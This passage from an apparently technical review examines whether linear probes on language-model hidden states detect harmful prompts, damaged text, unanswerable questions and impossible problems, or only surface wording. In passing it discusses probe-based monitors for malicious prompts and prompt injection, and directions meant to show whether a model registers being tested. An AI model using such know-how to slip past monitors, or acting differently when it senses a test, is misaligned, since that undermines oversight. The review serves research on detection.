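These figures exaggerate how much the probes had lost. Each new test set contained only one class, and a probe that labelled everything harmless would score 100% on the harmless set and 0% on the malicious ones. If all the scores shifted down and malicious prompts fell below the old cut-off, the results could look much the same even if malicious prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. An AUC computed on both classes together would have shown whether this happened.

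Their test with rewritten prompts is more informative. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts and keep the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the structure of the originals. For malicious prompts from the benchmark AdvBench, with harmless training prompts from the instruction collection Alpaca, the probes classified these shares correctly:

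| Model | Original (malicious) | Harm removed, structure kept (harmless) | Harm removed, paraphrased (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes therefore labelled about three quarters of the harmless rewrites as malicious. Across all the datasets, they classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites correctly. Paraphrasing left the meaning equally harmless, so the recovery in accuracy must come from the change in wording and structure. Individual words also mattered. On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the false alarm rate was 40% to 80%.

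Two further results fit this explanation. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, mostly above 95%. Probes on the models' first layer, where little processing has taken place, reached 94% to 97.9% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also made PCA plots, in which the malicious prompts and their harmless rewrites overlapped while prompts from new datasets formed separate clusters. The separate clusters show that the model represents the datasets very differently. The overlap is weaker evidence that it represents the malicious prompts and their rewrites similarly, because a difference between "bomb" and "bread" could lie along a direction the plots leave out.

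The experiments show what these probes learned, but not whether the hidden states represent harm. The training data never included a harmless prompt with the structure of a malicious one, so a probe could fit the data without detecting harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. But this test used the original datasets, without the rewrites. Adding the safety question also changes the prompt, and may cause the model to compute something at the last token that it otherwise would not.

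### Probes that beat the text baselines

A probe can rely partly on surface cues and still detect something more. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict three yes-or-no labels for requests to an AI system that can use tools: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, for example by making a booking. The probes used the final prompt token's representations in four models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters.

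They designed part of their dataset to keep topic from predicting the labels. This part had 210 scenarios, each with one request for each of the eight label combinations, and all eight requests from a scenario went into the same data split. The other half of the training set came mostly from existing benchmarks, some of which supplied only one combination.

For comparison, Choo and colleagues trained three classifiers on the text alone. One counted words and word pairs, another also counted short strings of letters, and the third used vectors from E5, a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. They also wrote 220 deceptive requests whose wording suggested a wrong label. One gives the contents of a report titled "Current Stock" and then asks about them, which sounds like a request for live data although the answer is in the prompt. The table shows how often each method got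 all three labels right, where guessing would give 12.5%:

| Method | Ordinary requests | Deceptive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Text classifiers | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |

On ordinary requests, the probes outperformed the text classifiers by only 7 to 12 percentage points, so surface features could account for most of the probes' success. Deceptive wording lowered the probes' scores by 30 to 34 points and the text classifiers' scores by 45 to 50. The probes must therefore use some information that the text classifiers lack, but misleading words cause them to make errors too.

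With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was correct on 97% of deceptive requests about changing the world, compared with 73% for outside information and 67% for processing. The first category may have been easier to detect because its label depends on wording. Choo and colleagues defined it by the literal verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" does not count as a change even if the user intends to book. They also note that their design can't rule out every shortcut based on style.

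Asking the models to label requests was less accurate than probing them. With four worked examples in the prompt, the models got all three labels right for 54% to 69% of ordinary requests. The comparison is uneven because the probes had 1,600 labelled examples, but the models' own labels are still too inaccurate to be the standard for judging a probe.

### Five controls for a study of faulty arithmetic

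Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model detects that an arithmetic problem is missing a necessary number. The researcher takes 400 sound problems from a textbook and has a language model write 400 with a number missing. A probe at the last token has a held-out AUC of 0.98, and a t-SNE plot shows two clusters. But the faulty problems are also longer on average and use words such as "determine" where the textbook has "find".

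#### Shuffled labels

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If the AUC falls to about 0.5, luck is an unlikely explanation for the 0.98. If the researcher also picks the best layer in each shuffled run, the scores show how much that choice inflates the result.

Shuffling the labels can't expose a surface cue, because it breaks the labels' link to the cue as well as their link to the fault. The probe for reasoning type passed this test easily. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe sorted descriptions into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, and the shuffled control scored 10.6%, close to chance. But a classifier based on word counts reached 54.6%. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can't expose surface cues either, since they measure how much a probe can memorise.

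#### Length and word-count baselines

The researcher next trains one classifier on the number of tokens and another on word counts (a bag of words). Suppose their AUCs are 0.80 and 0.95. Word choice alone could then explain nearly all of the probe's 0.98. This doesn't prove that the probe uses word choice, since two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways, but the researcher no longer has evidence that it uses anything else.

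Kazei compared each probe with the best of four text baselines and found that the probe's advantage varied by task. Nearly every question about events after the model's training cutoff mentioned a year, and text features alone identified such questions with 94% to 95% accuracy, so the probe's 98.2% was less impressive than it looked. In predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, however, the probe beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points. All the refusals were to questions about events after the cutoff, so Kazei repeated the test on those questions alone, where the cutoff could not explain the result, and the lead grew to 9.6 points.

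Low baseline accuracy rules out only the surface features that the baseline can use. Word counts ignore word order, and a classifier trained on a few hundred problems can't learn that "work out" is similar in meaning to "determine". A classifier trained on vectors from a separate language model, like the one Choo and colleagues used, can use more of these features. High baseline accuracy can also mislead, because sometimes the fault is in the words themselves, as in "÷ 0".

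#### Regression on the cue

To remove the effect of length, the researcher fits a straight line for each coordinate of the hidden states on the training prompts,

predicted coordinate = a + b × number of tokens

and subtracts the prediction from the training and test prompts alike. If the probe's AUC only falls from 0.98 to 0.95, a linear effect of length can't account for the result. This is a reasonable test when both classes contain short and long prompts, as in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, where removing prompt length lowered the AUC from 0.881 to 0.842.

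The method corrects only for cues that the researcher has thought of and measured, and it can also remove too much. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that when a cue is closely correlated with the outcome, this kind of correction discards much of the real signal and accuracy can collapse. For instance, if leaving out a number usually makes a problem shorter, length is partly a consequence of the fault, so correcting for length also removes some of the real signal. In the extreme case, where the "cue" is whether the problem came from the textbook, the regression removes all of the signal, as it did for reasoning type.

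The regression correction can also fail in the opposite direction. *Confound-leakage* (2022) describes a simulation in which one feature had differently shaped distributions in two groups. After the regression, the groups' averages matched, but most of one group's values lay between those of the other. A non-linear classifier could still use the feature to tell the groups apart, which the correction was supposed to prevent.

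#### Another dataset

A probe that relies on the textbook's style should do badly on problems from elsewhere. The researcher therefore collects both sound and faulty problems from a single second source and tests the original probe on them without retraining it. If the AUC stays at 0.95, cues peculiar to the first collection can't explain the result, but cues common to both collections still could, for example if language models wrote the faulty problems in each.

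A drop in performance on new problems is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned a surface cue or the new problems may contain a different kind of fault. If the researcher reports accuracy instead of the AUC, the cut-off may also be in the wrong place. Lavi and colleagues saw performance fall on new datasets, but their direction still separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and choosing a new cut-off recovered some of the loss.

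#### Matched pairs

Matched pairs remove many cues at once, including ones the researcher hasn't thought of. The obvious way to make a pair is to delete the speed from "A train travels at 60 km/h for 3 hours. How far does it go?", but then every faulty problem is shorter and lacks a unit of speed. A better design combines two statements with two questions:

| | How far does it go? | How many seats does it have? |
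|---|---|---|
| A train travels at 60 km/h for 3 hours. | Sound | Faulty |
| A train with 60 seats travels for 3 hours. | Faulty | Sound |

Each statement and each question appears once in a sound problem and once in a faulty one. A problem's length, or any weighted count of its words, is the sum of a score for its statement and a score for its question. Such a sum gets as many of the four comparisons between a faulty problem and a sound one right as wrong, and any others are ties, so its AUC within the set is exactly 0.5. If a linear probe does better than this on scenarios it hasn't seen, the hidden states must contain information about how the statement and the question fit together.

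That information may still concern something other than the missing number. The sound problem about seats repeats the word "seats", and in both sound problems the question matches the topic of the statement. The researcher can add a problem whose statement is relevant but insufficient, such as "A train travels at 60 km/h through 3 towns. How far does it go?" If the probe scores this problem as faulty, matching topics alone don't explain its scores.

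Matched prompts also improve the training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested classifiers meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Training them on copies of the attacks with the instructions removed lowered their score on a test with such copies from 59 to 17 (lower is better). Matching can also reveal information that an ordinary probe misses. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), an ordinary probe identified a digit from an arithmetic problem only 12% to 27% of the time. After the average over ten variants of the same problem was subtracted, a probe identified it 79% to 88% of the time in three models. This method needs all ten variants, so it can show that the digit is present but can't read it from a single new prompt.

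Pairs still leave one cue in place, the wording that creates the contrast. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël put identical tasks into six framings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, then computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the 36 combinations. Directions from the same combination but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different combinations had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The choice of framing also determined whether the score appeared to rise or fall with model size.

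The researcher should therefore create the missing-number fault in many kinds of problem, such as those about trains, recipes and wages, and test the probe on kinds left out of its training data. More problems about trains would make the estimate for trains more precise, but they would not show whether the same direction works for recipes.

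## Damaged text and questions the passage cannot answer

The controls in the previous section are meant to separate a fault from the wording that goes with it. This is barely possible with damaged text, because the damage consists of odd wording. A question that its passage can't answer may be worded normally, and a reader can find the fault only by comparing the question with the passage. A high probe score is therefore stronger evidence that the probe detects the fault itself for unanswerable questions than for damaged text, as long as the unanswerable questions don't differ from the answerable ones in some other way.

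### Damage shows up after one layer

Garg and Beck tested their five pretrained models on three tasks: multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge), multiple-choice common-sense questions, and questions about a passage. They took up to 500 examples per task and damaged 10% to 100% of the text by deletion, replacement, misspelling or irrelevant insertions. With 50% of the text misspelled, one science question begins "George wnats to wram his hndas". With 50% replaced, it begins "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them", which a person could hardly follow.

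The probes detected damaged prompts almost perfectly from the earliest layers. On the science questions, the AUC averaged over the four kinds of damage was 0.95 to 0.97 after the first layer, depending on the model, and 0.98 to 0.99 five layers later.

The probes' success in such early layers suggests that they detect unusual tokens. The last token's vector starts out the same for every prompt, and the first layer's attention adds a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors, which don't yet contain any information about their neighbours. The result is close to a weighted word count, which is probably enough for these tasks. The tokenizer splits a misspelling such as "hndas" into rare fragments, replacement fills the text with "the" and "of", and the irrelevant sentences come from a fixed pool of 100. A classifier that only counted tokens might do about as well as the probes.

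Garg and Beck's 10-layer model for number sequences supports this reading. They damaged its inputs in three ways and probed every layer:

| Damage to the sequence | AUC after the first layer | Highest AUC at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers replaced by 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Numbers replaced by one outside the sequence's range | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Numbers replaced by one inside the range | 0.60 | 0.84 |

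A zero stands out in sequences whose numbers mostly run into the thousands. A replacement number inside that range is wrong only because it breaks the pattern, and detecting it takes several layers. Even this test doesn't isolate whether the model registers a broken pattern, because Garg and Beck used the same replacement number throughout a sequence and a probe could also respond to the repetition.

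### Predicting whether the model will recover

Users care more about whether the answer will be right than about whether the prompt is damaged. Garg and Beck counted a damaged prompt as recovered if the model's reply overlapped enough with the correct answer, and they trained probes on the damaged prompts to predict failures. After the first layer, the average AUC was 0.78 across all models and ranged from 0.75 to 0.80 for individual models. It improved little over the next few layers.

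Some of that 0.78 may come from the severity of the damage. Suppose half the prompts are lightly damaged and the model fails on 20% of them, while the other half are heavily damaged and it fails on 80%. A score based only on severity would have an AUC of 0.80, even though it couldn't predict which of two equally damaged prompts will fail. In a random pair of one failure and one recovery, the failure is more heavily damaged 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The two are equally damaged another 32% of the time, and ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

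For this reason, Garg and Beck also trained and tested probes within a single damage rate, where a score that measured only severity would get an AUC of 0.5. In the 10-layer model, the AUC at a fixed rate was 0.80 to 0.95. The predictor was the cosine similarity between the last-token vectors of the damaged prompt and its intact original, which a deployed system couldn't compute because it never receives the original. In the large models, the cosine was less informative, particularly for misspellings and irrelevant sentences, and a linear probe on the damaged prompt alone did better. But the average of 0.78 for those probes pools all the damage rates, so the probes might be measuring only severity.

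Two other things could raise the score. Failure depends only on the reply to the damaged prompt, so a question the model would get wrong even when intact also counts as a failure. A probe can therefore benefit from recognising hard questions. Each question also appears in many damaged versions. Garg and Beck used cross-validation that balances successes and failures across the folds, which doesn't by itself keep all versions of a question in the same fold.

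One proposed use of the probe is triage. Flagging the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk catches 16% to 33% of all failures, on average 2.6 times as many as random flagging would. Of the flagged prompts, 58% to 77% fail.

For example, suppose a system receives 1,000 damaged prompts and would answer 250 of them wrongly. It flags 100 prompts, and 65 of these are failures, which is 26% of all failures and in line with the average. The system can ask those 100 users to resend their text, or run a slower check, but 35 of them would have received correct answers without the delay. The other 185 wrong answers go out without a warning. The failure rate is 65% among flagged prompts and 25% overall, but it is still 21% among unflagged prompts, so the absence of a flag offers little reassurance. This is partly because the system can flag only 100 prompts, so even a perfect probe would miss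 150 failures. A spell-checker that flags the prompts with the most errors would be a fairer comparison than random flagging.

### Answers to questions that have none

Most work on unanswerable questions builds on Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They gave three models, with 11 billion to 30 billion parameters, passages paired with questions from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. One version of the prompt only asked for an answer. The other added a hint telling the model what to reply if the question had no answer.

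They also trained a logistic regression probe for each model and dataset, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the step where the model generates the first token of its reply. Two of the models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, have one network that processes the prompt and another that generates the reply, so this vector doesn't belong to a prompt token. It plays the same role as a final-token representation, because the model has processed the whole prompt but hasn't yet generated any of the reply.

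Slobodkin and colleagues report F1 scores for the unanswerable class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions judged unanswerable that really are) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the method catches). The scores for Flan-UL2 were:

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, plain prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Model's replies, prompt with hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
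| Probe, plain prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The last row is calculated from the number of questions of each type in the test sets. It matters most for Natural Questions, where 69% of the test questions are unanswerable and the probe's 87.3 is only about 6 points better than rejecting everything. Slobodkin and colleagues used a different baseline, a probe on the embedding layer, which scored between 15 and 48. That is worse than rejecting everything, so beating it proves little. They also used this baseline to judge transfer. Probes trained on one dataset did worse on the others but stayed well above it.

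With the plain prompt, Flan-UL2 answered nearly all of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, yet a linear probe could pick out many of them. The hint removed most of this gap between the replies and the probe, and on SQuAD 2.0 the replies then did slightly better than the probe. So a developer who wants the model to abstain should try changing the prompt before training a probe. However, the hint also lowered the score for answer quality on answerable questions by about 8% on average.

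The models were also closer to abstaining than their replies showed. Beam search, a common way of generating text, keeps several candidate replies and returns the most probable. When Slobodkin and colleagues kept more candidates, they more often found one that called the question unanswerable, even if the top candidate was an invented answer. A last-layer probe may partly detect the higher probability of such a reply.

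#### The plots

Slobodkin and colleagues used PCA to plot the same last-layer vectors in three dimensions instead of two. They used blue for answerable questions, red for unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and pink for unanswerable questions that it answered. The three groups were visibly separate, with pink between blue and red.

The gap between red and pink is unsurprising, because last-layer vectors have to differ when the replies begin with different words. The gap between pink and blue is more informative, because the model gave an answer in both cases. Slobodkin and colleagues interpret the position of the pink points as a sign that the model is uncertain.

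The blue group leaves out answerable questions on which the model abstained, which may have made the gaps look cleaner. The probe scores don't have this problem because they cover all the test questions.

#### Erasing the difference

Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether the model uses the answerability signal the probe detects by removing that signal from the hidden states. They used a projection that prevents any linear classifier from predicting answerability while changing the hidden states as little as possible. They computed the projection from Flan-UL2's last-layer vectors for the SQuAD training questions, then applied it while the model generated the first token of each reply to the test questions.

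The erasure lowered the F1 of the model's replies from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model became worse at abstaining on the right questions. It also lowered the share of exactly correct answers on answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%.

This is evidence that the model's output depends on the erased information. But the intervention was at the last layer, just before the model scores the vocabulary. Any direction that raises the score of "unanswerable" relative to ordinary answers would affect the output there, whether it represents the fault or only the choice of the next word. An intervention in the middle layers is more informative because the model still has processing to do.

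### Choosing a direction by its effect on abstention

Lavi and colleagues intervened in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They used SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, and the versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue that Slobodkin and colleagues prepared. RepLiQA's documents are not on the web, so a model can't answer its questions from memory. They prompted the model to check whether the question was answerable from the passage and to reply "unanswerable" if not.

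To choose among the differences in means for each layer and template token, they added each candidate to the hidden states and calculated

steering score = average over validation prompts of log [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the reply begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable" in both models. If a candidate raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the logarithm rises from −2.2 to 2.2. The highest-scoring candidate came from layer 16 of 32 for Llama on all four datasets, and from layer 26 or 27 of 48 for Gemma.

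When Lavi and colleagues added the chosen direction at the highest strength they tried, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted it at the same strength, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%. Some success was to be expected, because they had selected the direction for its effect on abstention and used validation examples both to select it and to measure these rates. Still, selection could find a direction with this effect only if at least one of the candidates had it.

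#### The cut-off problem

The direction's smaller loss on new datasets (7.4%, against 30.2% for logistic regression) is a loss of recall. That is a risky basis for comparison, because a method that rejects every question has perfect recall. Lavi and colleagues' full results for Llama show how much depends on the cut-off:

| Source of direction | Test set | Cut-off | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions accepted |
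|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | Original | 97.9% | 16.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | Recalibrated | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | Original | 18.5% | 99.6% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | Recalibrated | 78.1% | 87.0% |

With its original cut-off, the SQuAD direction has excellent recall on MuSiQue but misclassifies five out of six answerable questions as unanswerable. The scores of both classes shifted upwards together, so a new cut-off restores the balance between the two types of error.

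An F1 averaged over both classes is a fairer measure. With the original cut-offs, the direction beat logistic regression by 1.8 to 11.9 points on three of the datasets and lost by 8.4 to 12.2 points on MuSiQue. Recalibration raised the direction's average F1 over all combinations of datasets from 72.6 to 82.3. But Lavi and colleagues recalibrated only the direction. Badly placed cut-offs may have lowered logistic regression's scores too, and AUCs for both methods would have shown whether it ranked the questions worse. Recalibration also requires labelled questions from the new dataset, which a developer may not have.

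#### Questions without a passage

Lavi and colleagues also applied their directions to questions without a passage. After recalibration, F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions are philosophical, subjective or scientifically unsettled. On CREPE, the forum questions with false premises, it was only 59 to 62.

Wagner found that many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions can be identified by their vocabulary. A direction computed from questions about passages was not fitted to that vocabulary, so successful transfer to SelfAware is better evidence that the direction tracks unanswerability than a high score would be for a probe trained on SelfAware.

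CREPE has fewer surface cues, and every method scores lower on it. In Wagner's tests on five models, word counts reach an AUC of 0.59 on CREPE, logistic regression trained on CREPE's own questions reaches 0.69 to 0.73, and the difference in means reaches 0.74 to 0.78. A probe trained on SelfAware reaches 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, nearly as high as the logistic regression trained on CREPE, which suggests that the models represent the two kinds of fault in partly the same way. Questions about invented countries gave further support, since they have no words in common with SelfAware's philosophical questions. In the one model tested, a probe trained on SelfAware separated questions about invented and real countries with an AUC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware.

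#### Mislabelled questions among the errors

Lavi and colleagues examined 100 questions that their method had misclassified, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions. They attributed 53 errors to the direction and 26 to wrong labels. For example, one passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine, but the dataset labels a question about the ileum's location as unanswerable. In most of the other 21 cases, the passage contained the answer but didn't clearly connect it to the question, or the grammar made the question unclear.

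The method's scores are therefore somewhat too low, but the 26 cases can't simply be counted as successes, because Lavi and colleagues looked only at errors, and some of the apparently correct classifications must also match wrong labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 questions labelled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7 had answers.

### How the faulty questions were made

Whether these scores show that a model registers the missing answer depends on what else distinguishes the two classes in each dataset:

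| Dataset | Origin of the faulty questions | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers wrote new questions about the same paragraphs | Crowdworkers' habits of wording |
| Natural Questions | Another paragraph from the same article replaced the one with the answer | A looser match in topic |
| MuSiQue | Similar paragraphs replaced one or more of those needed | A looser match in topic |
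| SelfAware | Questions from other sources and categories | Subject and vocabulary |
| CREPE | Real questions from the same forum | Few obvious cues |

Swapping the paragraph keeps the wording of the question natural, and the same question can appear in both classes. But the new paragraph may be so far off topic that the mismatch alone shows the question is unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues found in 2018 that swapping makes the task easier. Their best system had an F1 of 83.0 on a test with swapped paragraphs and 67.6 on one with questions written by crowdworkers. Slobodkin and colleagues chose replacement paragraphs by similarity of meaning, which should make them harder to spot than the swapped paragraphs in the 2018 test, which were chosen by shared words.

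The crowdworkers' questions had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. In the sample of 100 questions, 21 swapped a name, number or date, and 20 used an antonym. For example, a paragraph gives a sea-level projection from a third assessment report, but the question is about the fourth. The topic is the same, so a reader can find the mismatch only by comparing details.

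SQuAD 2.0 is therefore the best of these datasets for testing whether a model detects that the passage lacks the answer. Asai and Choi got only 63% accuracy on it from the question alone. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained last-token probes on Gemma 2 with 2,000 SQuAD questions and got 85% to 90%. Answerable and unanswerable questions largely share the same paragraphs, so most of the extra 20 or more points probably come from the relation between question and paragraph.

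Transfer between datasets supports the same conclusion. On Natural Questions, Lavi and colleagues' SQuAD direction for Llama had an average F1 of 77.4 after recalibration, almost the same as the 78.7 for the direction from Natural Questions itself. Crowdworkers' habits can't explain this, because the questions in Natural Questions are Google searches and the paragraph is what makes them unanswerable. Transfer from Natural Questions to other datasets doesn't always work. Llama's direction from Natural Questions rejected 71% of MuSiQue's answerable questions even after recalibration.

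The probes also seem to detect something narrower than whether a question has an answer. Heindrich and colleagues tested their SQuAD probes on two sets of short artificial prompts. At the later of the two layers they studied, the probes did well on equations with an undefined variable, such as computing n × t when given n and u. They did badly on questions about a person's age, where the faulty version named someone unknown instead of a celebrity. The faulty equations, like the unanswerable SQuAD questions, lack necessary information in the prompt, while the questions about unknown people require information that is missing from the model's memory.

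#### The fault or the decision to abstain

A direction that predicts and controls abstention may represent the model's response more than the fault that prompted it. Lavi and colleagues selected their direction by how much it promoted the word "unanswerable", and they had already instructed the model in the prompt when to use that word.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that such directions partly reflect the response. They built matched pairs for three reasons to abstain: the question is ambiguous, such as asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out without specifying the 2006 version; it concerns something fictional, such as an invented novel; or it requests something harmful. From 64 pairs of each type, they computed a difference in means at the final token of Qwen3-4B and used it to steer the model.

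Each direction changed how often the model abstained on its own type of prompt, mostly when added in the middle layers, while random vectors had no such effect. Directions for one type also affected abstention on the other types, and the three directions partly aligned. An ambiguous film title and a request for help picking a lock have no fault in common, but the model should hold back from a direct answer to both, so the component the directions share is more likely to concern that response than a fault in the prompt.

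Directions from matched pairs also steered the model more strongly than directions from separately collected datasets. This fits the idea that separate collections add irrelevant differences to the direction. But Itai and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on pairs built the same way as the matched pairs, which favours the directions from matched pairs.

Unanswerable questions that a model answers anyway help show whether a probe is detecting the fault in the question or the model's decision to abstain. With the plain prompt, Flan-UL2 almost never abstained on MuSiQue, yet Slobodkin and colleagues' probe had an F1 of 78.3, about 21 points higher than labeling every question unanswerable would score. The probe can't have got that score by detecting decisions to abstain, because the model made hardly any.

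## Impossible and unsolvable problems: registering a fault without reporting it

Flan-UL2 is one example of a common pattern, in which a probe detects a fault but the model answers anyway. Several studies of mathematics and code use this pattern to argue as follows:

1. A linear probe can detect the fault before the model writes any of its reply.
2. The model replies as if nothing were wrong.
3. The model therefore has the information it needs and fails to use it.

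The conclusion matters to developers because a model that lacks the information probably needs better training, while a model that has it but doesn't use it may need only a different prompt or a small internal adjustment. But the argument also assumes that the probe detects the fault in the same prompts that the model wrongly answers, and that the model could use whatever the probe detects.

### How often models accept a flawed problem

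In 2025, most models rarely pointed out a flaw unless the prompt told them to look for one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested 15 models on mathematics problems with flaws such as a contradictory premise or a mistake in a partial solution. The models pointed out the flaw in 4.0% to 40.5% of problems without an instruction to check for errors, and in 53.5% to 77.9% with one. OpenAI's o4-mini had the widest gap, at 4.0% without the instruction and 74.2% with it.

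These results show that the models could find most of the flaws when told to check for errors, but the models may not have registered the flaws without that instruction. An instruction changes what a model computes, and checking for errors may be a step it otherwise skips.

Newer models object to flawed prompts more often. The Stack's *claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that, on a benchmark of nonsensical prompts, models from every vendor accepted at least half until the third quarter of 2025. Later Claude models objected to more than 90%, while GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to object. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a physically impossible one, without warning that a problem might be flawed. Three recent models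 together failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies (13%).

Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider after making rejection easier. They replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the models to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

Du and Hu could study only open-weight models, in which the failure is still common. They labelled replies to about 50 impossible prompts for each of eight combinations of model and question set. Of the 386 replies with a usable label, 202 (52%) were ordinary answers. Every prompt began with "Answer concisely", which may have made the models less likely to mention the fault.

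Such figures depend on what counts as rejecting a problem. Du and Hu accept any reply that recognises the fault, such as "undefined" or the name of the error Python would raise. If they had required an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer", none of the replies would have qualified. Under the grading rules of *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, a bare refusal counts as wrong, and the reply has to address what makes the question ill-posed.

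### Which impossible prompts the probe detects

Du and Hu contrast two explanations for the failure. Either the model doesn't represent that a request is impossible, or it does but the information doesn't reach its reply. They favour the second because a single direction separates impossible prompts from sound ones well, with an average AUC of 0.939 and a range of 0.841 to 0.993. The direction also doesn't simply track difficulty, since it separated hard sound problems from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61, compared with 0.96 for impossible and sound ones.

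A high average doesn't show that the probe detects the prompts that the model gets wrong. Du and Hu open their paper with two failures, the reply that cot(−540°) is 0 and the reply that the Python expression (1).startswith("1") is True. Both belong to categories where the probe does comparatively badly. These are some of the AUCs from an earlier set of eight models:

| Kind of impossible prompt | Example | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
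|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of a negative number | √−9 in the reals | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| Trigonometric function where it is undefined | cot(0) | 0.674 | 0.870 |
| Python method that the object lacks | (5).append(1) | 0.625 | 0.892 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.552 | 0.958 |

The probe is almost perfect where one or two symbols reveal the fault. It is much less reliable where detecting the fault takes knowledge or calculation, such as recognizing that −540° is a multiple of 180°. In those categories the model may not represent the fault, although the probe uses one direction for all categories and another might work better for matrices. Even so, the two examples that introduce the argument don't illustrate it well.

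Another of Du and Hu's results suggests that the signal is weaker when the model answers an impossible prompt than when it recognises the prompt as impossible. Using only impossible prompts, they subtracted the average hidden state of those the model answered from the average of those it recognised as impossible, for each of four models. The resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.38 with the impossibility direction across the eight combinations. The cosine was positive in all eight, and the confidence interval excluded zero in five.

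A positive cosine means that the prompts the model answered score lower along the impossibility direction, on average, than the prompts it recognised. We would expect this if the models fail partly because they represent the fault weakly. The cosine does not show how large the difference is. A direct check would be to compute the AUC for separating the sound prompts from only those impossible prompts that the model answered. If it stayed near 0.94, the claim that the information is present but unused would be much stronger.

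### The angle between impossibility and refusal

Du and Hu explain the unused signal by comparing its direction with the one for refusal. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu computed this refusal direction as a difference in means between 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. If models used the same mechanism to reject impossible requests, the two directions should align. Their average cosine was 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. Du and Hu conclude that the refusal mechanism does not detect the impossibility signal.

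Du and Hu measured that cosine after using null-space projection to remove the directions along which sound prompts vary most. Without the projection, the average cosine is 0.240 and the highest is 0.781, an angle of 39 degrees.

A small example shows how projection can produce this difference. Suppose the impossibility direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If sound prompts vary mostly along the first coordinate, projection removes it and leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8), whose cosine is 0. The second cosine is the better description if the first coordinate records only topic and wording, but if that coordinate also helps to mark a request as invalid, projection has removed a real overlap.

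The removed part accounts for 81% of the full-space cosine on average. It may hold more than topic and wording, because it separates impossible prompts from sound ones almost as well as the full vector. The refusal direction alone separates the mathematics prompts with an average AUC of 0.834, so impossible prompts tend to lie further towards refusal than sound ones. The model's later layers take the whole vector as input, so the full-space figures are more relevant to what those layers can detect.

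Even so, the full-space cosines mostly support Du and Hu. The high ones all come from one small model, Gemma-3-4B, which has 0.531 on mathematics and 0.781 on code. No cosine exceeds 0.28 for the other ten models.

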